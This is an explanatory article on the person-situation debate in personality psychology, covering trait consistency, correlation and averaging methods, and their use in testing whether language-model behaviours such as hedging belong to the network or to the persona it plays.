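# The person-situation debate in psychology and persona-invariance tests for language models

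## Traits, situations, networks and personas

The person-situation debate is a controversy in personality psychology over whether people's lasting qualities or their circumstances explain how they behave. It has roots in the 1920s and grew heated after 1968, when the psychologist Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that people act too differently from one situation to the next for broad traits to explain much of their behavior. The debate has since become less heated. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, held that both sides were right, the situation side about what someone does at a given moment and the person side about how someone tends to act over long periods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, no mainstream party disputes that people differ in their dispositions, but how to describe those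 differences remains an open question.

Researchers who study large language models, the AI systems behind chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar question. These systems can answer as a doctor, a pirate, or the polite assistant that users normally see. A given behaviour may be a trait of the trained system or only of the character it is playing.

Suppose a user tells a chat model to answer as a doctor and asks whether a mole looks dangerous. The reply is full of hedges like "may" and "in most cases", which could simply be how a good doctor would answer. The user then tells the same model to answer as a pirate and asks where the treasure is. The model replies that it may be on the island, but that much depends on the tides. Fictional pirates seldom hedge, so the hedging now seems to come from the model and carry over into whatever character it portrays. But the model may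 still be playing its usual assistant character with a few pirate details added, and two characters are too few to tell.

A child may leave the answer key alone during a school test and cheat at a party game the same afternoon. In a 1928 study, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, supposedly without risk of discovery, in settings such as a classroom, a play session and a party. Krahé (1992), in *Personality and Social Psychology*, reports that a child's conduct in one setting was a poor guide to the same child's conduct in another. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation".

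It may be premature to attribute the behaviour in the pirate example to the model because it stayed the same when the character changed. It may also be premature to conclude from the other example that the child has no trait of honesty. Psychologists spent decades working out why such inferences are premature when made about people.

### The basic terms

A trait is a lasting disposition that distinguishes a person's behaviour from other people's in a characteristic way. In *Character and Consistency*, the philosopher John Doris (2002) settles on a conditional that can be checked against behaviour. If a person has a trait, they will show the relevant behaviour under the relevant conditions with a probability markedly above chance. An honest person may therefore lie now and then, but the conditions under which they are usually truthful have to be reasonably varied. The Internet Encyclopedia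 of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the example of someone who tells her friends the truth but consistently lies to her parents and teachers, and few people would call her honest.

The definition also requires that individuals differ. If everybody hedges about next month's weather, that hedging reveals nothing about anyone in particular. Biologists and psychologists disagree over how much evidence a trait requires, but according to *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous*, a study of facial behaviour, they generally agree that the individual must account for at least some of the variation in the behaviour.

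People also mean two different things when they ascribe a trait. They may only be summarising what someone has done so far, or they may be claiming that something in the person produces the behaviour and will go on producing it. Krahé calls these the summary view and the dispositional view. "This model hedges" is ambiguous in the same way. It can be a summary of the replies collected so far or a claim about a disposition, which needs much more support because it extends to prompts that nobody has tried.

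A situation is the set of circumstances in which a person acts, including who else is there and what is at stake. Occasions that resemble each other in the ways that matter form a kind of situation, such as sitting an exam. Researchers may sort occasions and acts into kinds differently from the people they study. Krahé, explaining the psychologist Gordon Allport's early objection to the honesty study, imagines a child who lies to escape punishment but has ample pocket money and so no reason to steal. The researcher classes both lying and stealing as dishonesty, but the child may not group them together.

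The network is the trained language model itself, a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that stay fixed whatever prompt a user types. It learns to portray characters such as a doctor or a pirate through training. In the first stage, pre-training, it learns to predict how a piece of text continues, using an enormous number of books, articles, forum threads and code. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what this requires with a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A good continuation depends on what David wants and what he would rather hide. Predicting text this well requires something like the work of an author who thinks through the people in a story, and a network that has learned to do it can continue text in a great many voices.

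In the second stage, post-training, developers lay the text out as a dialogue between a user and a speaker called the Assistant. The network writes the Assistant's turns, and the developers adjust the weights to favour helpful, accurate turns over wrong or harmful ones, which produces a default character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what in a language model could count as an individual, describes the Assistant as a privileged persona rather than one fleeting role among many. Marks and colleagues go further in their persona selection model, on which users of a chat program deal mainly with this character.

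A persona prompt instructs a language model to answer as a particular kind of person or character. The character is the speaker that the network then portrays, which is normally the Assistant when there is no persona prompt. The example above therefore involves one network, two persona prompts and two characters. In everyday talk, people often don't distinguish the network from the character. "Claude is cautious" can describe either the network's weights or the Assistant, and it can be true of one but false of the other.

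### The persona-invariance test

A comparison by Marks and colleagues shows why anyone would hope to separate the two. Suppose a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted a character who gets things wrong, or may actually believe the claim, in which case any other character in the book could make the same mistake. Anything that recurs across characters who have no reason to share it is a clue to the author.

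The simplest form of the persona-invariance test applies this idea to a network. A researcher gives one network the same tasks under many persona prompts and records some behaviour. The researcher then treats whatever stays the same across prompts as a candidate property of the network and attributes the rest to the personas.

The persona-invariance test borrows from psychology, with the network in place of the person and the persona prompt in place of the situation. A model that hedges both as a doctor and as a pirate is then like a child who is honest both in an exam and in a party game. Several papers on language models cite the person-situation debate, but the step from the debate to this test is largely an argument assembled from two separate literatures, neither of which has established it. The mapping is also open to doubt because a persona prompt asks for a different speaker, whereas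 a child at a party is still the same child. The character could just as well take the place of the person. Later sections test the mapping.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a small experiment of this type. The researchers prompted several networks to adopt the same persona, either "pirate" or "scientist", and gave each network text that it had generated itself and text that other networks had generated. They measured entropy, which is high when a network spreads its predictions over many possible next words and low when it concentrates them on a few. Entropy was lower on a network's own text under either persona, which is a kind of persona invariance. However, the size of the effect varied with persona in one network, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Entropy there was lowest when the Assistant had both produced and received the text, a little higher when another persona did both, and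 higher again when the two personas differed.

Invariance across personas means little unless the network actually portrays the characters. If it ignores the word "pirate", the hedging pirate is just the Assistant again and the invariance is trivial. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) checks for this with a simple classifier trained to guess, from the text alone, which of 43 personas an AI agent had been given. The classifier was right only 32.6% of the time, but chance would be 2.3%, so the personas clearly affected the text.

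The test also needs characters who would behave differently from the default. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) had six models play characters in 40 stories and compared each character's choices at 3,846 decision points with the same model's choices without the persona. In about three-quarters of cases, the default choice was already one the persona would accept. These cases resemble the hedging doctor, since no one can tell whether the character or the network produced the behaviour when both would have done so. When the two differed, the model held back where the persona would have pressed on. These cases resemble the hedging pirate and provide most of the evidence.

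### Five things called consistency

The word "consistent" has caused a good deal of trouble in the debate, because, as Krahé complains, the participants did not always make clear which meaning they had in mind. At least five are in play:

- The same absolute level: a child tells two lies a day at home, two at school and two at summer camp.
- The same rank among individuals: everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative guest is also the most talkative person in the queue.
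- Repetition over time, or temporal stability: a student who arrives punctually for this Monday's lecture does so on the following Mondays.
- Sameness across kinds of situation, or cross-situational consistency: the student who is punctual for lectures also returns library books when they are due.
- A stable pattern of variation, or an if-then signature: a man is aggressive towards people under his power and friendly to those with power over him, and he is like this whenever one looks.

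The example of the talkative guest comes from *The Person-Situation Debate*, part of a personality textbook published by W. W. Norton. The example of the selectively aggressive man comes from Mischel's *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004).

These senses overlap, since either level or rank can be compared across time or across kinds of situation. From here on, cross-situational consistency always means keeping one's rank from one kind of situation to another. Temporal stability does not imply it. Doris, for example, accepts that people repeat their behavior when much the same situation recurs but denies that they behave similarly across different situations.

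The distinction between level and rank is a problem for the simple persona-invariance test, which looks for "whatever does not change" and so requires the same absolute level of a behavior in every persona. Krahé reports that even defenders of traits regard this requirement as a straw man when applied to people. Nobody expects a talkative person to talk equally everywhere. A network that hedges half as much when playing a pirate as when playing a doctor would fail the test, although it might still hedge more than every other network in both roles. To find out, a researcher needs to compare several networks and check whether the one that hedges most as a doctor also hedges most as a pirate.

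### Correlation and share of variance

Researchers usually answer questions about rank with a correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two sets of scores go together. For example, every child could be scored for honesty once in the classroom and once at the party. If the children who score high in one setting also score high in the other, *r* is close to +1. If they score low in the other, *r* is close to −1. If one score doesn't help predict the other, *r* is near zero. In the honesty study, the correlations between different measures of deceit ranged from −.003 to .312.

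W. W. Norton's textbook makes such numbers easier to interpret with a familiar example and a conversion into correct guesses. A weather station's elevation correlates at −.34 with its average daily temperature, so even a relationship that everyone knows about can have a modest coefficient. If blind guessing would succeed half the time, a correlation of *r* raises the success rate to about .50 + *r*/2. A correlation of .40 therefore gives 70% correct predictions, and the highest figure from the honesty study gives about 66%.

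Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. The share of variance that something explains is the fraction of this spread associated with differences in that thing. For two sets of scores, this share is the square of their correlation, so *r* = .40 corresponds to .16, or 16%. That sounds much less impressive than 70% correct, but both figures describe the same relationship, so how strong it seems depends on which one an author reports.

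When researchers have many scores from each person, they can calculate an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, a recent study of people in daily life, found values for momentary states ranging from .48 for extraversion to .58 for agreeableness. Roughly half of the variation therefore came from differences between people, and the rest from changes within each person from one moment to the next.

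The same calculation can be applied to personas. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) had language models write three self-introductions for each of many personas and measured several features, including the use of hedging words. The intraclass correlation for hedging was .27 in Llama-3.1-8B and .41 in Qwen3-4B. The persona therefore accounted for roughly a quarter to two fifths of the variation in hedging, and most of the rest was variation between introductions written for the same persona.

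The share of variance a factor explains depends partly on how widely a study varies that factor. *Stable Personas* (2026) tested how steadily language models portray people with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The persona explained 92.3% of the variance in the characters' self-reports and 89.5% in observers' ratings, while the choice of model explained 0.3% and 2.6%. These figures don't show that the choice of model hardly matters, because the researchers deliberately set the personas far apart, from low to high intensity, and then scored them on an ADHD index. If the personas had differed only slightly in their symptoms, they would probably have explained a much smaller share, even with the same models.

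The hedging pirate raises a further problem, because only something that varies can explain variance. If a single network hedges to exactly the same degree under every persona prompt, its hedging has no variance to divide into shares. The network's contribution is in the average. Judging whether that average is high or low, and so whether it is distinctive of this network, requires at least one other network for comparison.

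## Mischel's case that behaviour is inconsistent across situations

Psychologists had long made comparisons of this kind with people, scoring many individuals on the same behaviour in several situations. Mischel reviewed four decades of their results in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). According to his 2004 essay, researchers assumed that someone with more of a trait than other people would show more of the matching behaviour in many different kinds of situation. People would therefore keep their rank from one situation to another, and the correlations between situations would be high.

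### The early studies

Hartshorne and May's honesty tests belonged to a larger inquiry that also covered altruism and self-control. *Vindicating virtue* (Croom, 2014) reports a total of 33 behavioural tests and 10,865 children, aged 8 to 16, from 23 communities across the United States. Some of the tests took place at home or during athletics, and the researchers also collected ratings of each child's reputation from classmates and teachers. The behavioural tests correlated with one another at only about .20 on average. By the conversion given earlier, someone who knew a child's result on one test could guess the result on another correctly about 60% of the time, against 50% for blind guessing. This is much weaker than we would expect if children had a general quality of honesty that held across situations.

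In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of extraversion and introversion in 51 boys at a summer camp. He collected daily records of incidents in 21 situations, such as how much of the time a boy talked at table and how much he worked or played alone. The average correlation across situations was about .14. According to Mischel, the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to leave personality research for social psychology. Other researchers kept finding much the same thing for the next fifty years or more.

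Both studies have weaknesses. The title of Newcomb's monograph calls his subjects "problem boys", so his figure may not hold for boys in general, and his records depended on what observers remembered. A single test of honesty is also a noisy measure. A child may cheat because they are having a bad day, or stay honest because they didn't notice the chance to cheat, and such random error pulls correlations towards zero. Seymour Epstein later argued that averaging over many occasions removes much of this error (see the next section). Critics had started to dispute Hartshorne and May's statistics by 1934.

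### The argument of 1968

Mischel's case against broad traits has four steps:

1. If people have broad traits, they keep their rank on the relevant behaviour from one kind of situation to another.
2. When researchers measure behaviour directly, people keep their rank only weakly.
3. Scores on personality questionnaires also predict behaviour weakly, with correlations of about .20 to .30.
4. Broad traits therefore explain little of what people do.

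Mischel concluded that, with the possible exception of intelligence, "the concept of personality traits as broad response dispositions is thus untenable" (quoted in Krahé, 1990, *Situation cognition and coherence in personality*).

Hartshorne and May compared people's behaviour across situations to see whether they kept the same rank. Questionnaire studies compare behaviour with what people say about themselves, so a weak correlation could simply mean that the questionnaire is bad. For example, the most sociable guest at one party might be the most sociable at every party and still describe herself as shy. Mischel's case is stronger because both kinds of study found weak correlations.

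Trait theorists generally did expect people to keep their rank across situations, but with qualifications. Krahé explains that, on the dispositional view, a trait is a tendency that appears over a sufficient sample of situations, and only in situations that call for it. For example, people who never face danger have no chance to be brave. A low correlation between behaviour in a situation that calls for a trait and behaviour in one that doesn't is therefore weak evidence against the trait.

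Allport also objected that Hartshorne and May calculated their correlations over the whole sample. A low correlation therefore shows only that the children did not all change in the same way between settings. Each child might still have followed a consistent rule. For example, one child may lie whenever they risk punishment, while another cheats only when friends are watching. Anyone who knew these children well could predict their behaviour, but their differences would lower the correlation.

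Allport's objection defends the idea that individuals are consistent, but it weakens the case for broad traits. If every child has a private rule, "honest" is not much use for comparing children, and broad traits are mostly used to compare people. Krahé notes that Mischel himself made a similar point in 1979, when he wrote that people organise their behaviour by their own sense of which situations are alike.

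### The personality coefficient

Mischel called the correlation between questionnaires and behaviour the "personality coefficient". He defined it as the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers persistently find between almost any personality dimension inferred from a questionnaire and almost any outside criterion that is not another questionnaire (quoted in Funder, 2009, *Persons, behaviors and situations*). Mischel acknowledged that correlations between two questionnaires are often much higher. In 1980 Richard Nisbett raised the coefficient's upper limit to .40.

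Suppose 200 people fill in a sociability questionnaire and are then invited to a party. Half of them count as high scorers and half as low scorers, and half of the 200 accept. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, describe how to convert a correlation into correct guesses. Under their method, a correlation of .30 between score and acceptance means that 65 of the 100 high scorers accept, compared with 35 of the 100 low scorers. Someone who guessed that every high scorer would accept and every low scorer would decline would be right about 130 of the 200 people, or 65%.

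| | Accept | Decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Low scorers | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Predicting that high scorers will accept and low scorers will decline gives the right answer for 130 of the 200 people, compared with about 100 for guessing. The table slightly overstates the questionnaire's accuracy if sociability and the behaviour both vary by degree and the researcher has split each scale in the middle. Funder and Ozer give a closer approximation for that case, which adds a third of the correlation to .50 instead of half. The top left cell then holds 60 people, and 120 of the 200 predictions are correct. That advantage would help a caterer plan for the whole party, but it would not help much in predicting whether a particular guest will come.

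Mischel expressed the same correlation as a share of variance and wrote that it "accounts for less than 10 percent of the relevant variance". The arithmetic is right, since .30 squared is .09. Funder and Ozer object that squaring distorts comparisons between effects. They illustrate this with a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime, winning five cents if the nickel lands heads and ten cents if the dime does. The nickel's result correlates with the total payoff at about .45 and the dime's at about .89, so the dime's correlation is twice the nickel's, just as its value is. Squaring the correlations gives 20% and 80%, which makes the dime seem four times as important.

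The coin game also shows why no single cause can correlate very highly with an outcome that has many causes. If ten independent causes contributed equally to a behaviour and together fully determined it, each would correlate with it at only about .32, which is one divided by the square root of ten. With six such causes, each correlation would be about .41. Funder cites theoretical work that puts the highest correlation one could expect for behaviour with several causes at roughly .40. The personality coefficient is therefore about what one would expect if a trait were one of several important causes, and it does not show that traits are unusually weak causes.

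Funder and Ozer also compare Mischel's range with other findings in psychology. A review of 708 correlations, each pooled from many studies in social and personality psychology, found an average of .19, and three quarters of them were below about .29. The top of Mischel's range is high by that standard. The published average is probably too high, because journals tend to favour studies that find an effect.

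### Ratings and the language of traits

Researchers had always found consistency in ratings fairly easily. Jack Block sorted the evidence by type in 1977. According to Krahé's summary, ratings by people who knew someone well gave convincing support for stable traits, and self-reports often did too, but objective measures of behaviour in tests and laboratories gave results that Block called "extremely erratic".

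Mischel and other psychologists suspected that some of the consistency in ratings came from the raters. On this view, trait words are categories that observers use to organise what they see. A manager who thinks of "friendly" and "helpful" as belonging together may give an employee high marks for both after seeing only friendliness. The two ratings will then correlate because the manager associates the words, whether or not the employee is helpful.

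Associations between trait words could explain why ratings of friendliness go with ratings of helpfulness, but they explain much less well why different raters agree about individuals. Two managers who share a language will both associate the two words, but that gives them no reason to agree that Anna is friendlier than Ben. Krahé cites several studies in which people's ratings of themselves were related to observers' ratings of them. She also cites a 1988 article in which Douglas Kenrick and Funder collected evidence that cannot be explained by observers' biases or by similarities between trait words. Some agreement could still come from gossip, or from everyone having watched Anna in the same office, so agreement is better evidence that Anna differs from Ben than that she is friendly everywhere.

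Part of the criticism about language still holds. In 1986 Myron Rothbart and Bernadette Park found that people need more instances to apply a favourable trait word such as "honest" or "kind" than an unfavourable one such as "cruel", and fewer instances to withdraw it. A child who cheats once in ten opportunities may therefore no longer be called honest, while one who is cruel once in ten may quickly be called cruel. Both children have been equally consistent, but people apply the two words differently.

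### Comparing traits with situations

Many readers also concluded from the low correlations that situations must be what really controls behaviour. Funder sets out this "situationist" argument in his W. W. Norton textbook: personality predicts behaviour only up to a low limit, so situations matter more, which means that personality tests are a waste of time and people are wrong to see so much character in one another.

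In 1983 Funder and Ozer tested the comparison by working out correlations for some of the most famous experiments in social psychology. Researchers had usually reported these as differences between groups, which made them hard to set beside the personality coefficient. The textbook lists the results:

| What the experimenters varied | What they measured | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for praising a dull task | Change of attitude to the task | −.36 |
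| Being in a hurry | Helping | −.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping | −.38 |
| Isolation of the victim | Obedience | .42 |
| Closeness of the authority figure | Obedience | .36 |

The minus sign for bystanders means that people helped less when more bystanders were present. The figures for obedience come from Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. All five effects are close to the supposed ceiling of .40 for personality.

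The study of hurry shows that a correlation of this size can reflect a large difference in behaviour. John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a talk, in some cases on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in an alley, coughing and groaning. Croom reports that 63% of the students with time to spare offered help, as did 45% of those in a moderate hurry and 10% of those who believed they were late. Few people would call that a small effect, yet the correlation between hurry and helping was only −.39. Anyone who treats this experiment as a classic demonstration of the power of situations cannot easily dismiss a correlation of .40 for a trait.

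Some readers concluded from the calculation that situations were unimportant too. Funder and Ozer regard this as a misreading. They thought the experiments deserved their fame, and wanted only to show that the experiments' effects were in roughly the same range as the supposed limit for personality.

The table makes the comparison look more precise than it is. Darley and Batson analysed only 40 students, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −.39 runs from about −.09 to −.63 by the usual formula. Funder and Ozer now warn that effects of .40 or more in psychology are likely to be gross overestimates. Famous experiments are also unrepresentative. A broad review of social psychology found an average effect of .21, and a smaller survey of personality research found the same average.

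Baumeister (2020) argues in *Do Effect Sizes in Psychology Laboratory Experiments Mean Anything in Reality?* that laboratory effects are often artificially large, because experimenters design the setting to capture one effect and screen out everything else. If he is right, we cannot use the 1983 figures to estimate how strongly hurry or bystanders influence people on an ordinary day. The figures do show that, on a common scale, the evidence usually offered for powerful situations was no stronger than the evidence that readers had taken as proof of weak traits.

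Weak correlations between traits and behaviour do not show that situations have strong effects. A questionnaire that correlates with behaviour at .30 leaves 91% of the variance unexplained, but this includes measurement error and the effects of traits the questionnaire did not cover, as well as the effects of the situation. Researchers cannot attribute all of it to the situation without measuring the situation's effect.

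Low consistency of rank doesn't show that the situation has a large effect either. Suppose four children tell one, two, three and four lies a day at home, and the same children tell two, four, one and three at school. The correlation between home and school is zero, but the average is 2.5 lies in both places, so the setting makes no difference to the overall amount of lying. The changes come from how particular children respond to particular settings, or from chance. Suppose instead that every child tells ten more lies a day at school than at home. The setting then has a large effect, but the children keep their order and the correlation is 1.

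The same holds for networks and personas. If several networks ranked differently on how much they hedge when the prompt changed from doctor to pirate, that would not show that the pirate prompt reduced hedging. Researchers would have to compare average hedging under the two prompts to find that out.

### What survives of the critique

Funder argues that nobody who follows the research can still seriously maintain several of the charges against traits, including that they exist only in the observer's mind and that their relations with behaviour are too small to matter. He has defended traits throughout the debate, so he is not a neutral judge, but the evidence on life outcomes supports him about size. Funder and Ozer describe a 2007 review by Brent Roberts and colleagues, who found that personality traits predicted mortality, divorce and success at work about as well as intelligence and socio-economic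 status did. None of the correlations with mortality exceeded .24 and most were below .10, so dismissing traits because of such small correlations would also mean dismissing poverty as a cause of early death.

The claim that ordinary people overrate personality is less settled. Social psychologists call this supposed mistake the fundamental attribution error, and textbooks commonly present it as fact. Funder and Ozer say they know of no study that has quantitatively compared how much people think personality influences behaviour with how much it actually does. Without such a comparison, neither side can say that people misjudge its influence.

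Mischel complained that personality research in the 1960s relied overwhelmingly on questionnaires, with little direct evidence about behaviour to test them against. Funder calls this the most powerful criticism in the book, and it still applies. He thinks that many of his colleagues went back to relying on questionnaires once they felt that the idea of traits was no longer under threat. A researcher can hand out one questionnaire about aggression and another about self-esteem, correlate the two and publish the result without ever seeing anyone act aggressively. Funder warns that the field may be inviting another critique like Mischel's. He makes the same complaint about social psychologists, who often measure behaviour by clicks on a screen.

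The basic finding that the same person behaves quite differently as situations change has also held up, and Mischel calls it a widely accepted truism. Psychologists still disagree about how to interpret the variation. Many treated it as noise to average away, while Mischel went on to look for if-then signatures in it.

In his 2004 essay, Mischel rejects the usual reading of his book, that personality is unimportant and situations explain behaviour. He calls the arguments over which accounts for more variance futile, and says both sides missed the point. According to him, the book's main message was that psychologists must include the situation in how they conceive of and assess personality. The book gives this account some support, because it criticises broad traits for failing to capture people's "extraordinary adaptiveness", and so treats changing behaviour between situations as an ability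 rather than a lack of character.

His critics' reading had some basis in the same book, which called broad traits untenable and coined the term "personality coefficient" for their weak predictions. Psychologists who measured traits for a living had good reason to take that as an attack. Mischel recalls a student bursting into his office to report a question on a state licensing examination in psychology: "Which psychologist does not believe in personality?" The correct answer was Mischel. He looked up his old conclusions and decided not to change them. He wrote that the examiners could leave their question as it was if personality means describing people with broad adjectives that take no account of the situation.

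## What averaging over many situations recovers

In 1979 Seymour Epstein answered Mischel with an argument from the theory of mental tests. A pupil might misread a digit in an arithmetic problem or know the answer by heart, so pupils' results on any two problems correlate only weakly, while their scores on two long arithmetic tests correlate strongly. Epstein treated each act as a single test question. Whether a child cheats on a particular afternoon is a one-item test of honesty, and such tests would correlate weakly even if children differed a good deal in how honest they are. Krahé reports that, in Epstein's view, a trait can predict only how someone acts on average.

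Epstein tested the effect of averaging in four studies. In the first, people reported their own emotions every day for a month. For six pleasant emotions, such as feeling happy or calm, reports on the first day correlated with reports on the second at an average of .36. Epstein then averaged each person's odd-numbered days and even-numbered days separately, and the two averages correlated at .88. Correlations from one day to the next differed widely between measures (−.04 for self-punishment and .81 for discharging tension), but correlations between the averages were mostly between .70 and .90.

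People's reports about themselves might be stable only because their self-image is, so in Epstein's second study an acquaintance of each participant recorded that participant's impulsive and sociable behaviour for 14 days. The third study collected objective measures for 12 days, including heart rate and borrowing a pencil from the tutor. In both studies, behaviour looked more stable the more days Epstein averaged.

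The fourth study is the most relevant to the personality coefficient because it compared behaviour averaged over 14 days with scores on standard personality questionnaires. According to *Consistency Within and Across Situations*, a textbook chapter on psychological measurement, Epstein's averaged measures could produce correlations above the usual ceiling of .30.

Averaging did not work equally well for everyone. When Epstein calculated the stability of pleasant emotions for each person separately, the figures ran from .13 to .95.

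### The Spearman-Brown formula

Psychologists had been able to predict the effect of averaging since 1910, when Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for it:

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Here *r* is the correlation between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another, and *k* is the number of situations averaged. The result, *r_k*, is the reliability of the average, meaning its expected correlation with a second average over *k* comparable situations. It rises with *k* because averaging preserves a person's consistent tendencies and partly cancels out the effects specific to each situation.

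Newcomb's camp study had 21 situations and an average correlation of .14. The top of the fraction is 21 × .14 = 2.94 and the bottom is 1 + 20 × .14 = 3.80, so the reliability is about .77. Other numbers of situations give these values:

| Situations averaged | Expected reliability when *r* = .14 |
|---|---|
| 1 | .14 |
| 5 | .45 |
| 10 | .62 |
| 21 | .77 |
| 50 | .89 |

The correlation that disappointed Newcomb is therefore compatible with fairly reliable differences between the boys. The formula also fits Epstein's first study. With *r* = .36 and about 15 days in each half of the month, it predicts a correlation of .89, and he found .88.

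The formula assumes that every situation measures the same disposition equally well, that chance influences on behaviour in one situation are unrelated to those in another, and that new situations resemble the old ones. Real data can violate the first assumption without changing the result. Suppose that ten of the 21 situations are meals and games, the other eleven are chores, and behaviour correlates at .30 within each group and at zero between the groups. The average correlation over all pairs is still about .14 and the formula still gives about .77, even though the boys now have two unrelated dispositions, so a reliable average does not prove that there is a single trait.

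The second assumption fails if the same bias enters every measurement. Someone who likes high numbers will report strong feelings every day and look stable for that reason alone. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, tested for this by measuring how participants used the rating scale and how much they wanted to look good. Removing both influences lowered the stability of positive mood over three weeks only from .79 to .76.

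### Traits as distributions of momentary states

The simplest way to define a trait by averaging is to count acts. Buss and Craik's *Act Frequency Approach* (1983) defines one person as more dominant than another if observers record more dominant acts by the first, and predicts that the difference will continue. A count leaves out how widely a person's behaviour varies, which William Fleeson set out to measure.

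Fleeson's 2001 paper *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* reported three studies that followed people through two to three weeks of everyday life. In this method, called experience sampling, participants might carry a small computer and rate several times a day, from 1 to 7, how extraverted or conscientious they are being at that moment. Psychologists call such a momentary level of behaviour a state. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. According to *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, one person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than people's averages differed from each other. It varied as much as emotion does, and few people think of a passing emotion as a trait.

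But when Fleeson compared people's averages in one week with their averages in another, the correlations were typically around .9. The Spearman-Brown formula explains how averages can be this stable when single reports vary so much. The intraclass correlation of .48 for extraversion, mentioned earlier, is roughly the correlation to expect between two randomly chosen reports from the same people. With 20 reports in each average, the formula gives an expected correlation of about .95.

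Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher later pooled many such studies and again found more variation within people than between them. *How Stable, Really?*, which describes that work, adds that people's scores on ordinary trait questionnaires predicted the general level of their behaviour, so the averages are related to what trait psychologists had been measuring.

Fleeson proposed that a trait is the whole distribution of a person's states, so one person can be more extraverted than another overall and still be less extraverted at many moments. Suppose that Anna's extraversion centres on 4.5 and Ben's on 3.5, and that each varies around that centre with a standard deviation of 1. If both follow a bell curve and vary independently, Ben will be more extraverted than Anna at about one moment in four. But if we average each person's extraversion over 20 moments, Anna's average will almost always be higher.

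Fleeson found that people differed stably in the width of their distributions as well as the centre. For extraversion, the width partly reflected how strongly someone reacted to cues in the situation. Later evidence suggests that, for emotions, the width is less stable than the centre. In *The stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect*, Shryock, Condon and Weston used two experience-sampling studies to estimate how many reports per person a measure needs before it correlates at .50 with itself a year later. The mean needed an average of 14 reports. The standard deviation needed 42, and for many emotions it never reached that correlation.

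A distribution describes behaviour without explaining it. Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015), in *Whole trait theory*, therefore divide a trait into a descriptive part, which is the distribution of states, and an explanatory part, which is the mental processes that produce those states, such as a person's goals and how they interpret the situation. Anna may talk more at a given moment because she wants to make friends, and less an hour later because she wants to finish an essay.

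### Repeating one situation or sampling many

Mischel accepted that averages are stable, but he and Philip Peake objected in 1982 that Epstein had averaged over repeated occasions in the same situation, when he should have averaged over different situations. One late bus barely changes a student's average punctuality over thirty Monday lectures, but that average still reflects anything peculiar to lectures, so it may not predict well whether the student returns library books on time.

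Mischel and Peake observed conscientious and friendly behaviour at a college, in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. Averaging over repeated occasions made behaviour look much more stable over time but barely more consistent across situations. Mischel also reports that students' impressions of their own consistency correlated with their stability within one type of situation but not with their consistency across types, which may explain why people believe in broad traits.

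Other psychologists disputed these results. According to Krahé, two teams reanalysed the same data and found substantially more consistency across situations than Mischel and Peake had. Diener and Larsen's study offers a separate test. They gave 42 students at the University of Illinois watches whose alarms went off at random times, twice a day for six weeks, and collected 3,512 reports of what the students were feeling and doing. They could then compare each student's average at work with the same student's average during recreation, and estimate what the correlation would be for one moment of each:

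| Response | Averages at work and recreation | Single moments |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | .98 | .67 |
| Positive mood | .77 | .11 |
| Physical activity | .54 | .04 |
| Feeling sociable | .01 | .00 |

The figures include a correction for measurement error, and each average covers about 28 reports. For mood and physical activity, Epstein was right that averages can correlate much more strongly than single moments do, even across two quite different kinds of situation. For sociability, even the averages were uncorrelated, so the students who most wanted company at work were no more likely than anyone else to want it in their free time.

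Diener and Larsen also found that the responses most stable over time tended to be the most consistent across situations. Stability and consistency correlated at .81 over 32 ratings, a closer link than Mischel and Peake's results suggested. But a response can be more consistent than others without being very consistent, and most responses were somewhat more stable than consistent.

The table also shows why comparing correlations between studies is risky. A researcher who averages 50 reports will usually get a higher correlation than one who averages five, even if the underlying tendency is no stronger. Ratings by friends have the same problem, because a friend has in effect averaged over an unknown number of occasions.

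### Climate and weather

Mischel's other objection applies even to an average over many different situations. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare averaging with the study of climate. It is useful to know that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but meteorologists who recorded only such averages would learn little about the processes that change the weather and would have to give up forecasting it. Similarly, the man who is aggressive only towards people under his power may have the same average level of aggression as someone with the opposite pattern, and averaging treats the difference between them as error.

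Krahé describes a third criticism, made by Thomas Monson and colleagues in a 1982 paper. They argued that a trait may predict a larger collection of acts better simply because the collection is more likely to include one setting where the trait predicts well. Once their set included such a setting, adding more settings did not raise the correlation. They concluded that psychologists would do better to find out which settings are predictable than to average over all of them.

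Trait theorists reply that people usually want to know how someone behaves on average. Funder points out in his W. W. Norton textbook that someone choosing a roommate or an employee needs to know what that person will be like to live or work with over months, more than what the person will do at a particular time and place. Calling someone friendly is normally a claim about their behavior over time, so it would be odd to withdraw it because they were bad-tempered one morning.

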